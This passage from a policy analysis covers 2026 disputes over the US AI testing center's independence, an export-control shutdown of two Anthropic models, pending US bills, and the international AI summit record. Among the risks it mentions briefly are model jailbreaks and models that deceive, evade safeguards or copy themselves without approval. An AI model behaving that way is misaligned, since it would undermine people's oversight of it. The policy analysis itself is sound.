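The White House became involved in running the center before the public disputes. In about April 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to co-manage it, according to a Commerce official cited by CNA in October. The White House also removed Collin Burns as the center's director in April.

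In May an announcement of the center's new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI disappeared from its website. Transformer reported that the Commerce Department took it down without explanation. A Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, said White House officials ordered the removal while they were finishing an executive order on frontier models. Neither report suggests that the agreements ended.

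Trump signed the order on June 2. Within about a week, Cairncross and other officials had told the center to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government put the order into effect. The official reason was therefore timing, but some officials told the Journal that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing. Others were upset because they thought the order gave a new group work that the center already did.

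The order partly supports that complaint. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) notes that the order put the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency in charge of a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability, and let the NSA director decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. A civilian body that published its results fit awkwardly with that scheme. Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on June 30 asking them to let the center publish "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

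On August 13 Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, asked Lutnick to justify by September 1 both the removal of the agreements and the block on reports. He was also worried by press reports that the center's latest published evaluations no longer covered whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. Trump's own AI Action Plan had told the center to study this and, where appropriate, publish the results.

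ABC News was too sweeping when it reported in November that the center had stopped making its reports public. The halt lasted about five weeks for some models. CAISI (2026) published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 17, nine days after completing it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed on July 23, and NIST also lists an item on GLM-5.3, which came out in August.

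All three are Chinese models. The reports on particular models that NIST lists from 2025 and 2026 cover only Chinese systems. The last ones on American systems covered joint tests with Britain in 2024, under President Biden. So the center stopped publishing reports on American models well before June 2026, although the June instruction made it harder to resume.

There is no sign that officials altered the published reports. The GLM-5.2 assessment includes findings that an administration seeking American dominance might not welcome, such as that the model's overall capabilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released only six months earlier. It also found the model potentially harder to hijack than other Chinese open models. But publishing results for only one country's models can mislead readers even if every result is accurate. Someone relying on the center's reports would learn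 that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop cyberattacks, but much less about the weaknesses of the American products they are more likely to use.

The administration planned to move the three senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, CNA reported on October 12. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the center's leaders closer to decisions on AI. On November 8, ABC News carried an Associated Press report that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The report relied on two former officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

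Formally, the center still answers to the director of NIST and through him to the commerce secretary, whom Congress can question. An instruction given outside this chain may leave no record of who gave it. Congress and the public have already struggled to get records on a related subject. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the national cyber director's office declined to hand over key documents on the voluntary testing framework. The office had agreed to a September settlement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued under the Freedom of Information Act.

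### The June export-control decision

The center's lack of influence was clearest in the decision to withdraw two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On June 12 the Commerce Department imposed a license requirement on them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The act exempts such decisions from the usual federal rules on court review of agency actions, so companies have few ways to challenge them.

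According to a letter from five senators, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), the department then ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. The department let a set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls entirely on June 30. It never published the security concern behind the order. Officials later described that concern as a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards.

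Transformer reported that the center seems to have tested the model days earlier, and that its director at the time, Chris Fall, received a briefing on what the model could do. The following Monday he held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. But Transformer reported that the outcome depended on a struggle among people with access to the president, including the investor David Sacks, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to help restore access.

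The officials may have had secret evidence that outweighed the center's tests, or they may have given the tests little attention. Nobody outside the government can tell which, because it published neither the tests nor any such evidence. If the center had been free to publish, the officials could still have overruled it, but they would have had to explain why.

The senators were still trying to find out who had decided what on August 3. They asked for the role of each agency, including the center. They also asked how the administration would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk, which is the kind of technical question the center exists to answer.

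### Is it good to be close to power?

Critics of the new reporting line told the Associated Press that the White House could politicize decisions about cybersecurity or biological weapons, and that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, was more concerned that framing model safety as a national security matter favors secrecy and overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Analysts told the Journal that the center would probably stop sharing findings with the public if security agencies gained more control.

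Others think a center closer to the president could gain prominence and perhaps money. Their best evidence is the June episode, when the center had the distance from the White House that critics want to preserve, but its tests apparently had little influence. If its senior staff had worked alongside Kratsios and Cairncross, they might at least have been present for the discussions.

Supporters of close ties to government can also point to Britain, whose institute has always been part of the government. Transformer judged that it has more influence across government than the US center does. The UK institute feeds its findings into regulation and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. It is also well funded, although Britain gave it a large budget from the start, before Leung or anyone else there had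 much influence.

Leung's two jobs could also conflict. As the prime minister's adviser, she has to consider investment and good relations with AI companies, but she also helps run tests that could embarrass those companies. Nothing suggests that this has changed any findings. Because the arrangement is public, a parliamentary committee can ask her about it, which would be harder with an informal reporting line.

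Closeness to decision-makers can mean that testers report results to them, or that they tell testers what they may publish. In Britain, it seems to mean mostly that testers report results. In Washington, the known interventions of May and June both removed information from public view, and the center has yet to receive the extra money or a permanent director. The White House has asked Congress for a larger budget, and Transformer reported that the center was expected to have a "crucial" part in the voluntary testing standards. If that happens, the optimists will have a stronger case.

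### What the companies control

An institute independent of ministers would still depend on the companies it tests, because it would need their consent to see a model before release. The Associated Press contrasted the center with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. That agency buys its test cars from dealers, so it doesn't need the manufacturer's permission.

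Institutes can thoroughly test models whose weights anyone can download, and publish the results without upsetting a partner. The most capable models are closed, however, so an institute has to consider whether a harsh report would lose it access to the next one. This gives both institutes a reason to be frankest about Chinese open models, even without instructions from ministers.

The Kimi K3 tests show that limited access can constrain testing even when secrecy is not an issue. Moonshot AI released the model on July 16 but did not plan to publish the weights until July 27, so the institutes tested a version hosted by someone else. The hosting setup limited them to a selective set of tests. They based their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, and it was less certain than their estimates for other models, which drew on more tasks and more subjects.

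The public often learns about closed models through the companies that develop them. OpenAI and Anthropic used their own safety documents to describe vulnerabilities that the UK institute had found, so the companies chose the wording and emphasis. This disclosure is better than none, but readers can't check whether the institute raised anything that the companies left out.

Companies also supply money and equipment, such as the model credits that OpenAI and Anthropic have offered to Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab. Anthropic is one of the outside backers of the UK institute's Alignment Project. In the United States, IFP has proposed a NIST Foundation to help pay for training and recruiting the center's staff. Private donors could give to it, probably including the companies with the greatest interest in AI testing. Donations would not necessarily lead to favorable findings, but donors could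 use the threat of withdrawing support as leverage.

OpenAI has also lobbied for the center. In early June it called for the center to have more resources and responsibilities, and it talked to administration officials about preserving the center's power. This is evidence that the company respects the center's testers, as its policy chief, Chris Lehane, told reporters. The company also benefits from dealing with a small technical body that can't block a release, especially when the alternative is the security agencies. OpenAI's support doesn't discredit the center, but a tester isn't independent of the companies it tests if it relies on them to defend it in Washington.

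Private auditors have a worse version of the problem, because developers can limit their access and stop hiring them. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in and assign an auditor to each job, so that companies no longer choose who examines them. But the scheme would be voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad result could stay out.

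### Writing the center into law

H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would establish the center in law and give it a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill sets a deadline of 60 days after enactment for establishing the center (House Science Committee, 2026). Abolishing it or changing its basic tasks would then take an act of Congress. The stability could also help the center attract staff, according to Transformer.

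The law would do much less about the events of 2026, because a statute can require a center to exist while leaving the administration free to dismiss its director, leave the post empty or hold back its reports. According to PolicyRisk's *AI Security and Innovation Act*, evaluations would remain voluntary and confidential, and the bill would protect information that developers share from public disclosure and from use by regulators. That should reassure developers, who might share more, but it would also give officials a legal reason to refuse requests for documents. Roll Call reported that the bill also caps the number of "critical technical experts" the center can hire. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, offered an amendment to remove the cap and then withdrew it.

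Congress could protect publication by adding a duty to publish each assessment within a fixed period, with classified details removed and a written explanation of anything withheld. The safety board already has a duty to publish. The rule would cost almost nothing, but developers might share less if they knew a report would follow.

### Moving it out of NIST or the Commerce Department

The June 16 draft from the House Science Committee (2026) calls for a study of whether to move the center to another Commerce agency or make it its own agency, and whether it needs more powers and money. The Great American AI Act, the broader draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would move it out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, where it would license and oversee the private organizations that audit models.

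A separate agency would no longer compete with the rest of NIST for money, and its head could reach the secretary without going through the NIST director. But by most accounts the instructions behind the trouble in 2026 came from the White House, not NIST, and a new Commerce agency would be just as exposed to them. It might be more exposed, since a small agency with a politically appointed head would lose the protection of a large scientific body that few politicians want to fight.

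According to Transformer, some lawmakers would go further and move the center to the Department of Energy, War or State, because they see a conflict between testing for danger and the Commerce Department's main purpose, economic growth. That conflict is real, but each alternative also has a conflict. The Energy Department has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so it would be testing its own partners. The War Department was in court with Anthropic in 2026, and Anthropic would have good reason not to give it an unreleased model. All three departments also answer to the president, as Commerce does.

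### Creating a regulator

Three proposals would give the government the power that the center lacks. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

FRONTIER is the least prescriptive. The version introduced in July would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could license independent organizations to assess developers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's work in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". MONITOR, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.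 SAFE AI would put government evaluators inside the companies, and this would do the most to end testers' dependence on what developers choose to show them.

All three would therefore reduce the companies' control over testing, at least for the models they cover, but would do less to protect testers from politicians. An under secretary is a political appointee whom the president can dismiss, and the power to block a product worth billions of dollars would attract more lobbying than the center ever has. The struggle over Anthropic's models in June took place in a department with that kind of power, and the center's tests apparently did little to settle it.

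A licensing law could still improve on the June order. Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR as in effect formalizing the administration's current approach, but Congress could also require public criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal, all of which Schiff and the other senators asked the administration about in August. A company could then challenge a decision against it in court, where the government would have to produce its evidence. These safeguards would depend on the final text, and would protect companies more directly than testers. If a minister suppressed an evaluator's findings, the evaluator would still need a law requiring their publication.

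None of the bills is close to becoming law. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported in September that no part of Obernolte and Trahan's package had reached the House floor. Obernolte hoped to combine the pieces into one bill for a vote in December.

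## Attending, signing and hosting: the summit record

The AI summits are the fullest public record of what governments do together on AI safety. That record is easy to misread, because a government that "took part" may have sent two officials or paid for the whole event.

### What each form of participation costs

Accepting an invitation costs a government almost nothing. If anyone pays, it is the host, which has to answer for its guest list.

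Sending a head of government to a summit takes a day or two of the leader's time and costs the host a good deal of money. In UVEK's *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), a set of internal papers about the Geneva summit, officials from Switzerland's communications and foreign ministries expected leaders' attendance to add several million francs in security and protocol costs. Ministers need no special arrangements because Geneva already handles conferences at that level.

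A delegation's rank is a poor guide to whether its government will endorse a summit's declaration. The United States sent Vice President JD Vance to Paris in 2025 but declined to sign the declaration. A year later, a White House adviser led its delegation to New Delhi, and the United States endorsed that summit's declaration.

Sending institute staff to a summit takes them away from testing for several days, which is a bigger loss for the small US center than for the UK institute. Official lists name countries, not laboratories, so outsiders usually learn from the press, if at all, who attended.

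Endorsing a declaration takes some work by lawyers and diplomats before the summit. The EU needed its member states' agreement to endorse the Paris text. According to the Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025), the Council asked them in writing on February 5, 2025, extended the deadline twice and had every delegation's vote in favor by 7:09 the next evening, four days before the summit opened. India also settled its text early. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration (New Delhi, 18-19 February 2026)* (2026), a revised draft dated February 10, differs from the final version only in small language errors and a blank for the number of countries. A minister arriving for the summit therefore has little chance to change the declaration.

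Side agreements involve fewer governments and can be more demanding. The Seoul Statement of Intent suggested sharing information about models and building test data together, which a government can do only if it has specialists available.

Hosting is by far the most expensive form of participation. UVEK put Britain's cost for Bletchley at about CHF 43 million, or roughly £39 million at about 1.10 francs to the pound. That is more than half of what the UK institute received for all of 2025/26. UVEK put France's cost at €13 million excluding security in one paper and about CHF 11 million in another, and the exchange rate explains only part of the difference.

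Hosts choose the summit's theme and can advertise their own industry, so the amount a government spends on hosting is weak evidence of its concern about safety. UVEK noted that France used its summit to present itself as a center of innovation, and that governments at the summit outbid one another with investment promises in the hundreds of billions. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the New Delhi summit had secured over $250 billion in infrastructure commitments, according to Hindustan Times' *US, Russia, China among over 80 nations* (2026).

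There is no formal procedure for choosing a host. UVEK describes an informal trio of the previous, current and next hosts, and a candidate has to tell them it is interested. The Swiss minister Albert Rösti did so at Bletchley and again in Paris, more than a year before India confirmed the choice.

### Bletchley and Seoul

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the EU. China is on the list, and a UK government (2023) press release names it alongside the United States. The list is headed "The countries represented", so the countries that attended the summit were also the ones that agreed to the declaration. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024 without having attended.

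China was not part of the narrower agreement on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement from the summit's second day, lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies that recognized the importance of working together on testing. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

Six months later, at a video meeting on May 21, 2024, leaders of the same ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration and its annexed Statement of Intent on safety science. The network of institutes launched that November with the same members, except that Kenya joined and Germany and Italy did not. At the first summit, Britain and its partners had in effect settled who would cooperate on testing, and that group has hardly changed since.

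A wider group signed a ministerial statement on the second day in Seoul. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all three documents and records 27 countries and the EU as signatories of the statement. Brazil, China and Ireland had joined the Bletchley Declaration but did not sign the statement, while Mexico and New Zealand signed it without having joined the Bletchley Declaration.

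The Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* counted representatives from only 19 countries at the summit. Either eight governments signed the ministers' statement without being there, or the agency missed some, perhaps because they joined remotely. The signatures are therefore a poor measure of who attended in person.

### Paris and New Delhi

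The Paris statement says its participants came from over 100 countries, but they included companies, researchers and charities as well as governments. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published an early list of signatories with 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. The French presidency said more might sign, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025), and some did. Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* counted 61 countries, and Kirton's later figure was 62. The United States and Britain are on none of these lists.

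Press reports shortly before the Paris summit said the American delegation would include no technical staff from the US institute. Their absence mattered more to the institutes' work than the missing American signature, since the summit text assigned the institutes no tasks.

UVEK remarked that, apart from co-host India, few representatives of the global South came to Paris. That is hard to reconcile with a list that includes Cambodia, Djibouti, Kenya, Rwanda and Senegal. The Swiss officials may have meant the size or prominence of the delegations.

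About 118 countries took part in the New Delhi summit in February 2026. On February 21 the organizers announced 88 endorsements of the summit declaration, which Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) breaks down into 86 countries and two international organizations. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined afterward, bringing the total to the 91 given in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists Bangladesh but not yet Costa Rica or Guatemala. In all, 89 countries have endorsed the declaration, and about 29 seem to have attended without endorsing it.

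The United States, Britain, China, Russia, Ukraine, Israel, Iran, Cuba and Myanmar all endorsed the text, which was possible because it asks so little. China's attendance again did not match its endorsement. Reports described a thin Chinese presence at the summit, which fell during the Lunar New Year holiday.

The table takes the 28 original Bletchley countries and shows which of them are missing from each later text.

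| Text | Endorsers | Bletchley countries missing |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | None |
| Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | 18, including China and India |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Brazil, China, Ireland |
| Paris statement, February 2025, early list | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Israel, Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, UK, US |
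| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 89 countries, the EU and the UN's agricultural development fund | Nigeria, Türkiye |

Nineteen countries, counting New Zealand, have endorsed the most widely supported text at every summit. The number could be slightly higher, because the early Paris list is incomplete. Britain and the United States are not among the nineteen, but Chile, Rwanda and Ukraine are, although none of those three belongs to the network of institutes.

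Although the total number of endorsements grew, seven governments on the early Paris list did not endorse the New Delhi text: Djibouti, Monaco, Nigeria, South Africa, Thailand, Uruguay and the Vatican.

### How the wording changed

The texts changed along with the summits' official names, though Seoul complicates the story.

| Text | Dangers named | Testing | Voluntary measures |
|---|---|---|---|
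| Bletchley | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models, with most concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology | Developers are responsible for testing, and governments should build their own expertise | Encourages openness from developers, without using the word "voluntary" |
| Seoul | Help with chemical or biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | Outside evaluation of frontier models; institutes plan to share test data | Leaders note the companies' Frontier AI Safety Commitments |
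| Paris | Risks to "information integrity" | None | Notes the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits |
| New Delhi | None | Benchmarks on a voluntary shared platform | Uses "voluntary" ten times |

The word "risk" appears 18 times in the Bletchley Declaration, counting "risk-based". The dangers are described in general terms, and signatories mainly promised to build a shared scientific understanding of them and to develop policies at home.

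The ministers in Seoul were more specific about severe risks, even though that summit had added innovation and inclusivity to its agenda. One example was a model that could meaningfully help a non-state group make or use a chemical or biological weapon. They also listed deception, getting around safeguards, and models that copy themselves without human approval. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals before the Paris summit.

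The Paris statement contains no thresholds. Safety appears in one of its six priorities, in a list of adjectives: open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy. A separate paragraph praises the Bletchley and Seoul summits. The concrete projects the statement announces are in other fields. They include a platform for "public interest" AI and an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency. According to Climate Action, the agency's head gave April 10 as the observatory's launch date, a firmer deadline than the statement set for any safety work.

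The New Delhi Declaration does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". It has seven themes, which the hosts called "chakras". The theme on secure and trusted AI recognizes "industry-led voluntary measures" and a collection of tools that anyone may use. Governments only "take note" of most of the summit's products, a phrase that expresses neither approval nor disapproval in the United Nations, under a 2001 General Assembly decision. A government that endorsed the declaration therefore did not express approval of those initiatives.

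*Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) called New Delhi a decisive shift from theoretical hazards to spreading the benefits of AI, but the shift came earlier, since the Paris text had already dropped testing. Much of it also reflects India's priorities as host. India wanted affordable access to AI for countries that build few models of their own, and a text on that subject has little reason to define a severe risk. The shift is still a loss, because no summit text since May 2024 has included a call for governments to test anything.

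### The International AI Safety Report

The declarations moved on to other subjects, but the "State of the Science" report agreed on at Bletchley has continued from summit to summit. It is now called the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio still leads it, and Britain still commissions it.

An interim version came out in time for Seoul, and the two full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

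A government backs the International AI Safety Report by nominating an expert to its advisory panel. The panel comments on drafts, but the writers decide what the report says, so a government can back it without agreeing with every finding. Thirty governments nominated experts for the first full edition, as did the EU, the UN and the OECD. Press reports in February 2026 said that the United States had declined to back the second edition. That same month, it endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which does not mention any dangers of AI.

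The American position had been different in Seoul. President Biden's government joined the others in adopting the Statement of Intent, in which the leaders said they intended to use assessments such as this report "to guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate". The ministers also noted the interim version and looked forward to the final one. Neither the Paris nor the New Delhi text mentions the report, although the Paris text mentions plans for a separate UN scientific panel on AI.

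The report has continued despite this silence because it never depended on the declarations. It needs a chair, willing scientists and a government to run the secretariat. It is vulnerable because Britain has run the secretariat each time so far, and a British minister could end the arrangement to save money without breaking any international agreement.

### Geneva, June 2027

The fifth summit will take place at Palexpo, Geneva's exhibition center, on June 21 and 22, 2027. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the organizers' two priorities, first AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and second its safe and trustworthy use. The word "safe" has therefore returned to the official aims.

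Switzerland expects the main event to cost about CHF 6 million, roughly a seventh of what Bletchley cost. Blick's *Riesen-Gipfel in Genf* reported in August that it is saving money by inviting mainly ministers. UVEK conceded that leaders would attract more attention, but thought the difference would be smaller in Switzerland than in a large country with a powerful president. The summit will also run back to back with AI for Good, an annual UN event in Geneva, according to NDTV (2026). UVEK counted on it for the side program and for participants who would already be in town.

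Switzerland's offer to host the summit was for some time conditional on funding. In June 2025 the Federal Council, the country's government, supported the idea but ruled out extra federal money. The budget was then CHF 5 million. UVEK offered CHF 2 million and the foreign ministry about CHF 1.4 million in staff and services, which left a gap of about CHF 2 million. UVEK warned that Switzerland could not hold the summit unless the gap was filled. By about the end of the year, cantons, companies, foundations and universities had promised CHF 2.5 million, CHF 1.75 million of it in writing.

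Outside money on that scale raises the question of whether sponsors could influence the summit, especially if some are technology companies. The Federal Council has said that sponsors will not affect the agenda or the political results. It has not yet had to prove this, and publishing each sponsor's contribution would make the claim easier to check.

Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist who ran the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, is the Federal Council's delegate for the summit. She coordinates the preparations, helps set the summit's direction and recruits senior participants. UVEK leads the administrative work. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications plans a series of preparatory events, called Road to Geneva, where companies, researchers and civil society can propose ideas.

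In October 2026, members of all six groups in the National Council, Switzerland's lower house of parliament, asked the government to put extreme risks at the center of the 2027 AI summit in Geneva and to work toward results that others could verify, according to Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen*. They also wanted more resources and argued that being a good host was not enough.

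In November the government rejected an earlier motion calling for international rules on severe AI risks, though it shared part of the concern, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). But cash's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an* reported that the government was ready to accept the October group's motions. Under these motions, Switzerland would use the summit to seek internationally agreed minimum standards for the extreme risks of the most capable models, and would support a network for independent evaluation. The government gave no reasons for accepting them, and the National Council still has to vote.

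If the motions pass, they will fit poorly with the views of the minister in charge, Albert Rösti. In September he told an industry meeting that he wanted as little regulation as possible and that companies should write their own guidelines for trustworthy AI, according to Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026). He could still accept a minimum standard if it were voluntary, but a voluntary standard would add little to what companies promised in Seoul.

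Rösti wants the Geneva summit to produce a joint declaration that governments would develop further a year later in the United Arab Emirates. President Guy Parmelin said the Emirates would partner with Switzerland on the Geneva summit, according to Hindustan Times' *Switzerland to host 2027 AI Summit in Geneva; UAE in 2028*. Both countries are among the nineteen that have endorsed every summit's widest text, and neither belongs to the network of institutes.

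## Why governments join or decline

A government gives up almost nothing by endorsing a summit declaration, so a refusal needs explaining. The United States and Britain both refused to endorse the Paris statement in February 2025, then endorsed the New Delhi Declaration a year later. The United States made its case against such texts mainly in two speeches, while British officials have repeated the same few sentences almost word for word.

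### The American argument

Vance (2025), in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. He did not reject international rules altogether, and asked for "international regulatory regimes" that would foster the technology instead of strangling it. A year later Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, rejected global governance of AI outright. Together the two speeches make an argument in four steps:

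1. Global governance of AI means centralized control by bureaucracies.
2. Centralized control, especially when it focuses on safety and "speculative risks", slows the adoption of AI.
3. Slow adoption hurts countries, and developing countries most of all.
4. Countries therefore do better with their own rules and imported American technology.

Nothing the summits have produced looks like centralized control, since no summit has created a body that can give orders to a government or a company. Kratsios's example was the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which he accused, five months before its first session in Geneva, of maintaining an "atmosphere of fear". Vance's examples were two EU laws, the Digital Services Act and the GDPR, a data protection law. Those laws bind American companies, but the EU passed them for its own territory, so they are much closer to the local rules Kratsios recommends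 than to global governance.

Kratsios's and Vance's speeches are hard to reconcile. Kratsios urged countries to choose their own policies, while Vance said America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments increasing pressure on American technology companies. In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, a University of Oxford commentary, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green argued that an "America First" policy must also let other nations put their own interests and values first.

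Vance had some evidence that regulation slows adoption. He said that small firms face endless legal costs under the GDPR and that some have blocked European users. But the GDPR is a strict law with large fines, and a voluntary declaration has no such effect. Kratsios said that a lack of public trust and uncertainty about future rules also hold back adoption in the United States. He said that earning trust requires policy frameworks, some of them regulatory, that protect the public. He therefore accepts that good rules can speed up adoption, and the remaining dispute is over who should write them. A company that sells in many countries might well prefer one shared standard to a different one in each country.

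Kratsios compared AI with nuclear power, which he said the world had abandoned for decades. Accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl caused much of the public's fear of nuclear power, so the comparison is at least as good an argument for safety work as against it. Countries that export reactors also generally require buyers to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which makes the exports easier to defend at home.

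The speech itself offers little support for the claim about developing countries. Kratsios listed the cost of the equipment and a shortage of technical skill as the extra barriers these countries face, and scrapping every safety declaration would not change either.

Vance and Kratsios also argued that safety rules protect large companies from competition. Vance reasonably said governments should ask who benefits when a dominant company requests safety regulation. But as Tasioulas and colleagues pointed out, the Paris statement, which his government refused to sign, made preventing market concentration one of its priorities. And in New Delhi, Kratsios promoted the products of the same few dominant companies.

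The advice to build on American technology depends on whether the supply is secure. Kratsios promised that American companies would build infrastructure for other countries, telling them "it's yours". He also noted that President Trump had repealed the previous administration's export framework, which had put India in a second tier. The repeal was good news for India, but the episode showed that a partner's access can change from one president to the next. In June 2026, four months after the speech, the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic led the company to switch off two models for all its customers.

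Kratsios was right that no country can realistically build everything itself. Researchers from Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies reached a similar conclusion for most countries, but recommended "managed interdependence", which includes using several suppliers. A country can also download open models, including American ones, and keep running them whatever the US government decides. The case for importing technology is therefore much stronger than the case for relying on one country's closed models.

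A defender of the American position could argue that refusing to sign a declaration serves a purpose even though the declarations are not binding, because voluntary texts shape later rules and standards. There is good evidence that they do. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, defined an AI system for its voluntary AI principles, and the EU's AI Act now uses nearly the same definition. The network of institutes also grew out of a voluntary text, the Seoul Statement of Intent.

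However, the same evidence gives governments a reason to take part. The United States is an OECD member and endorsed the principles in 2019, during Trump's first term, so American officials had a say in wording that later entered European law. A government that expects a voluntary text to matter should want to help write it, and should refuse to sign only if it has failed to get acceptable wording.

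### Why Washington endorsed the New Delhi text

The United States did not explain why it refused to sign the Paris statement, according to the Law Gazette. *France’s AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, says American officials reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

The New Delhi Declaration kept some of those subjects. The version that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published has sections on energy-efficient AI and on giving more people access to the technology. The degree of obligation changed most. Signatories would cooperate "while respecting national sovereignty", and nearly every initiative in the text is labeled "voluntary". The declaration also favors policy frameworks "that enable innovation", which is close to what Vance had asked for in Paris.

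The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft dated February 10, already contained this wording ten days before Kratsios spoke, so American negotiators did not win it at the summit. They may have asked for it earlier, or India may have expected Washington to accept only a voluntary text, but the draft doesn't show which.

The two governments also had agreements to sign. On February 20 India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure AI supply chains, and signed a statement on AI with the United States. According to IANS's *US, India bet big on AI, reject fear politics*, both countries rejected the "paralysis of fear" in that statement and committed to aligning their regulatory systems. Relations had been poor for much of the previous year. Fortune (2026) described friction over India's purchases of Russian oil, and Roy (2026), in *India joins U.S.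 ‘Pax Silica’ semiconductor alliance easing tariff and energy tensions*, mentioned tariffs as well. Mohan (2026), in *India and the United States*, judged that the two agreements helped renew technology ties after the turbulence of 2025.

The American delegation went to the India AI Impact Summit largely to sell American AI. It included an under secretary of state and an under secretary of commerce, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The delegation announced a World Bank fund to help countries adopt AI, new export financing and a Peace Corps program that would send technical volunteers to countries importing American systems. It also promoted a plan for the US center to help develop standards for AI agents, which could give American companies an advantage if other countries adopt those standards.

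The United States most likely endorsed India's declaration because the milder wording removed its objections and India had just given it two agreements it wanted, so refusing would have damaged the visit for no gain. Trade alone cannot explain the endorsement, because the United States also wanted to sell AI in Europe in 2025 and still refused France's text. Milder wording alone cannot explain it either. Kratsios told the other delegations that they should not join "purely symbolic" international efforts, so he had little reason to sign a text merely because it was harmless. If the combined explanation is right, the endorsement is weak evidence about whether the United States would accept a declaration that included testing.

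### Britain's refusal in Paris

The British government said the Paris statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not address the harder questions about national security. Twycross (2025), a government minister in the House of Lords, gave the same two reasons in a letter five months later.

Both criticisms of the statement were accurate. It named only one danger, to the integrity of information, and contained few concrete actions. But governments can sign a text despite such flaws, and most did. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, said in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the statement the government disagreed with.

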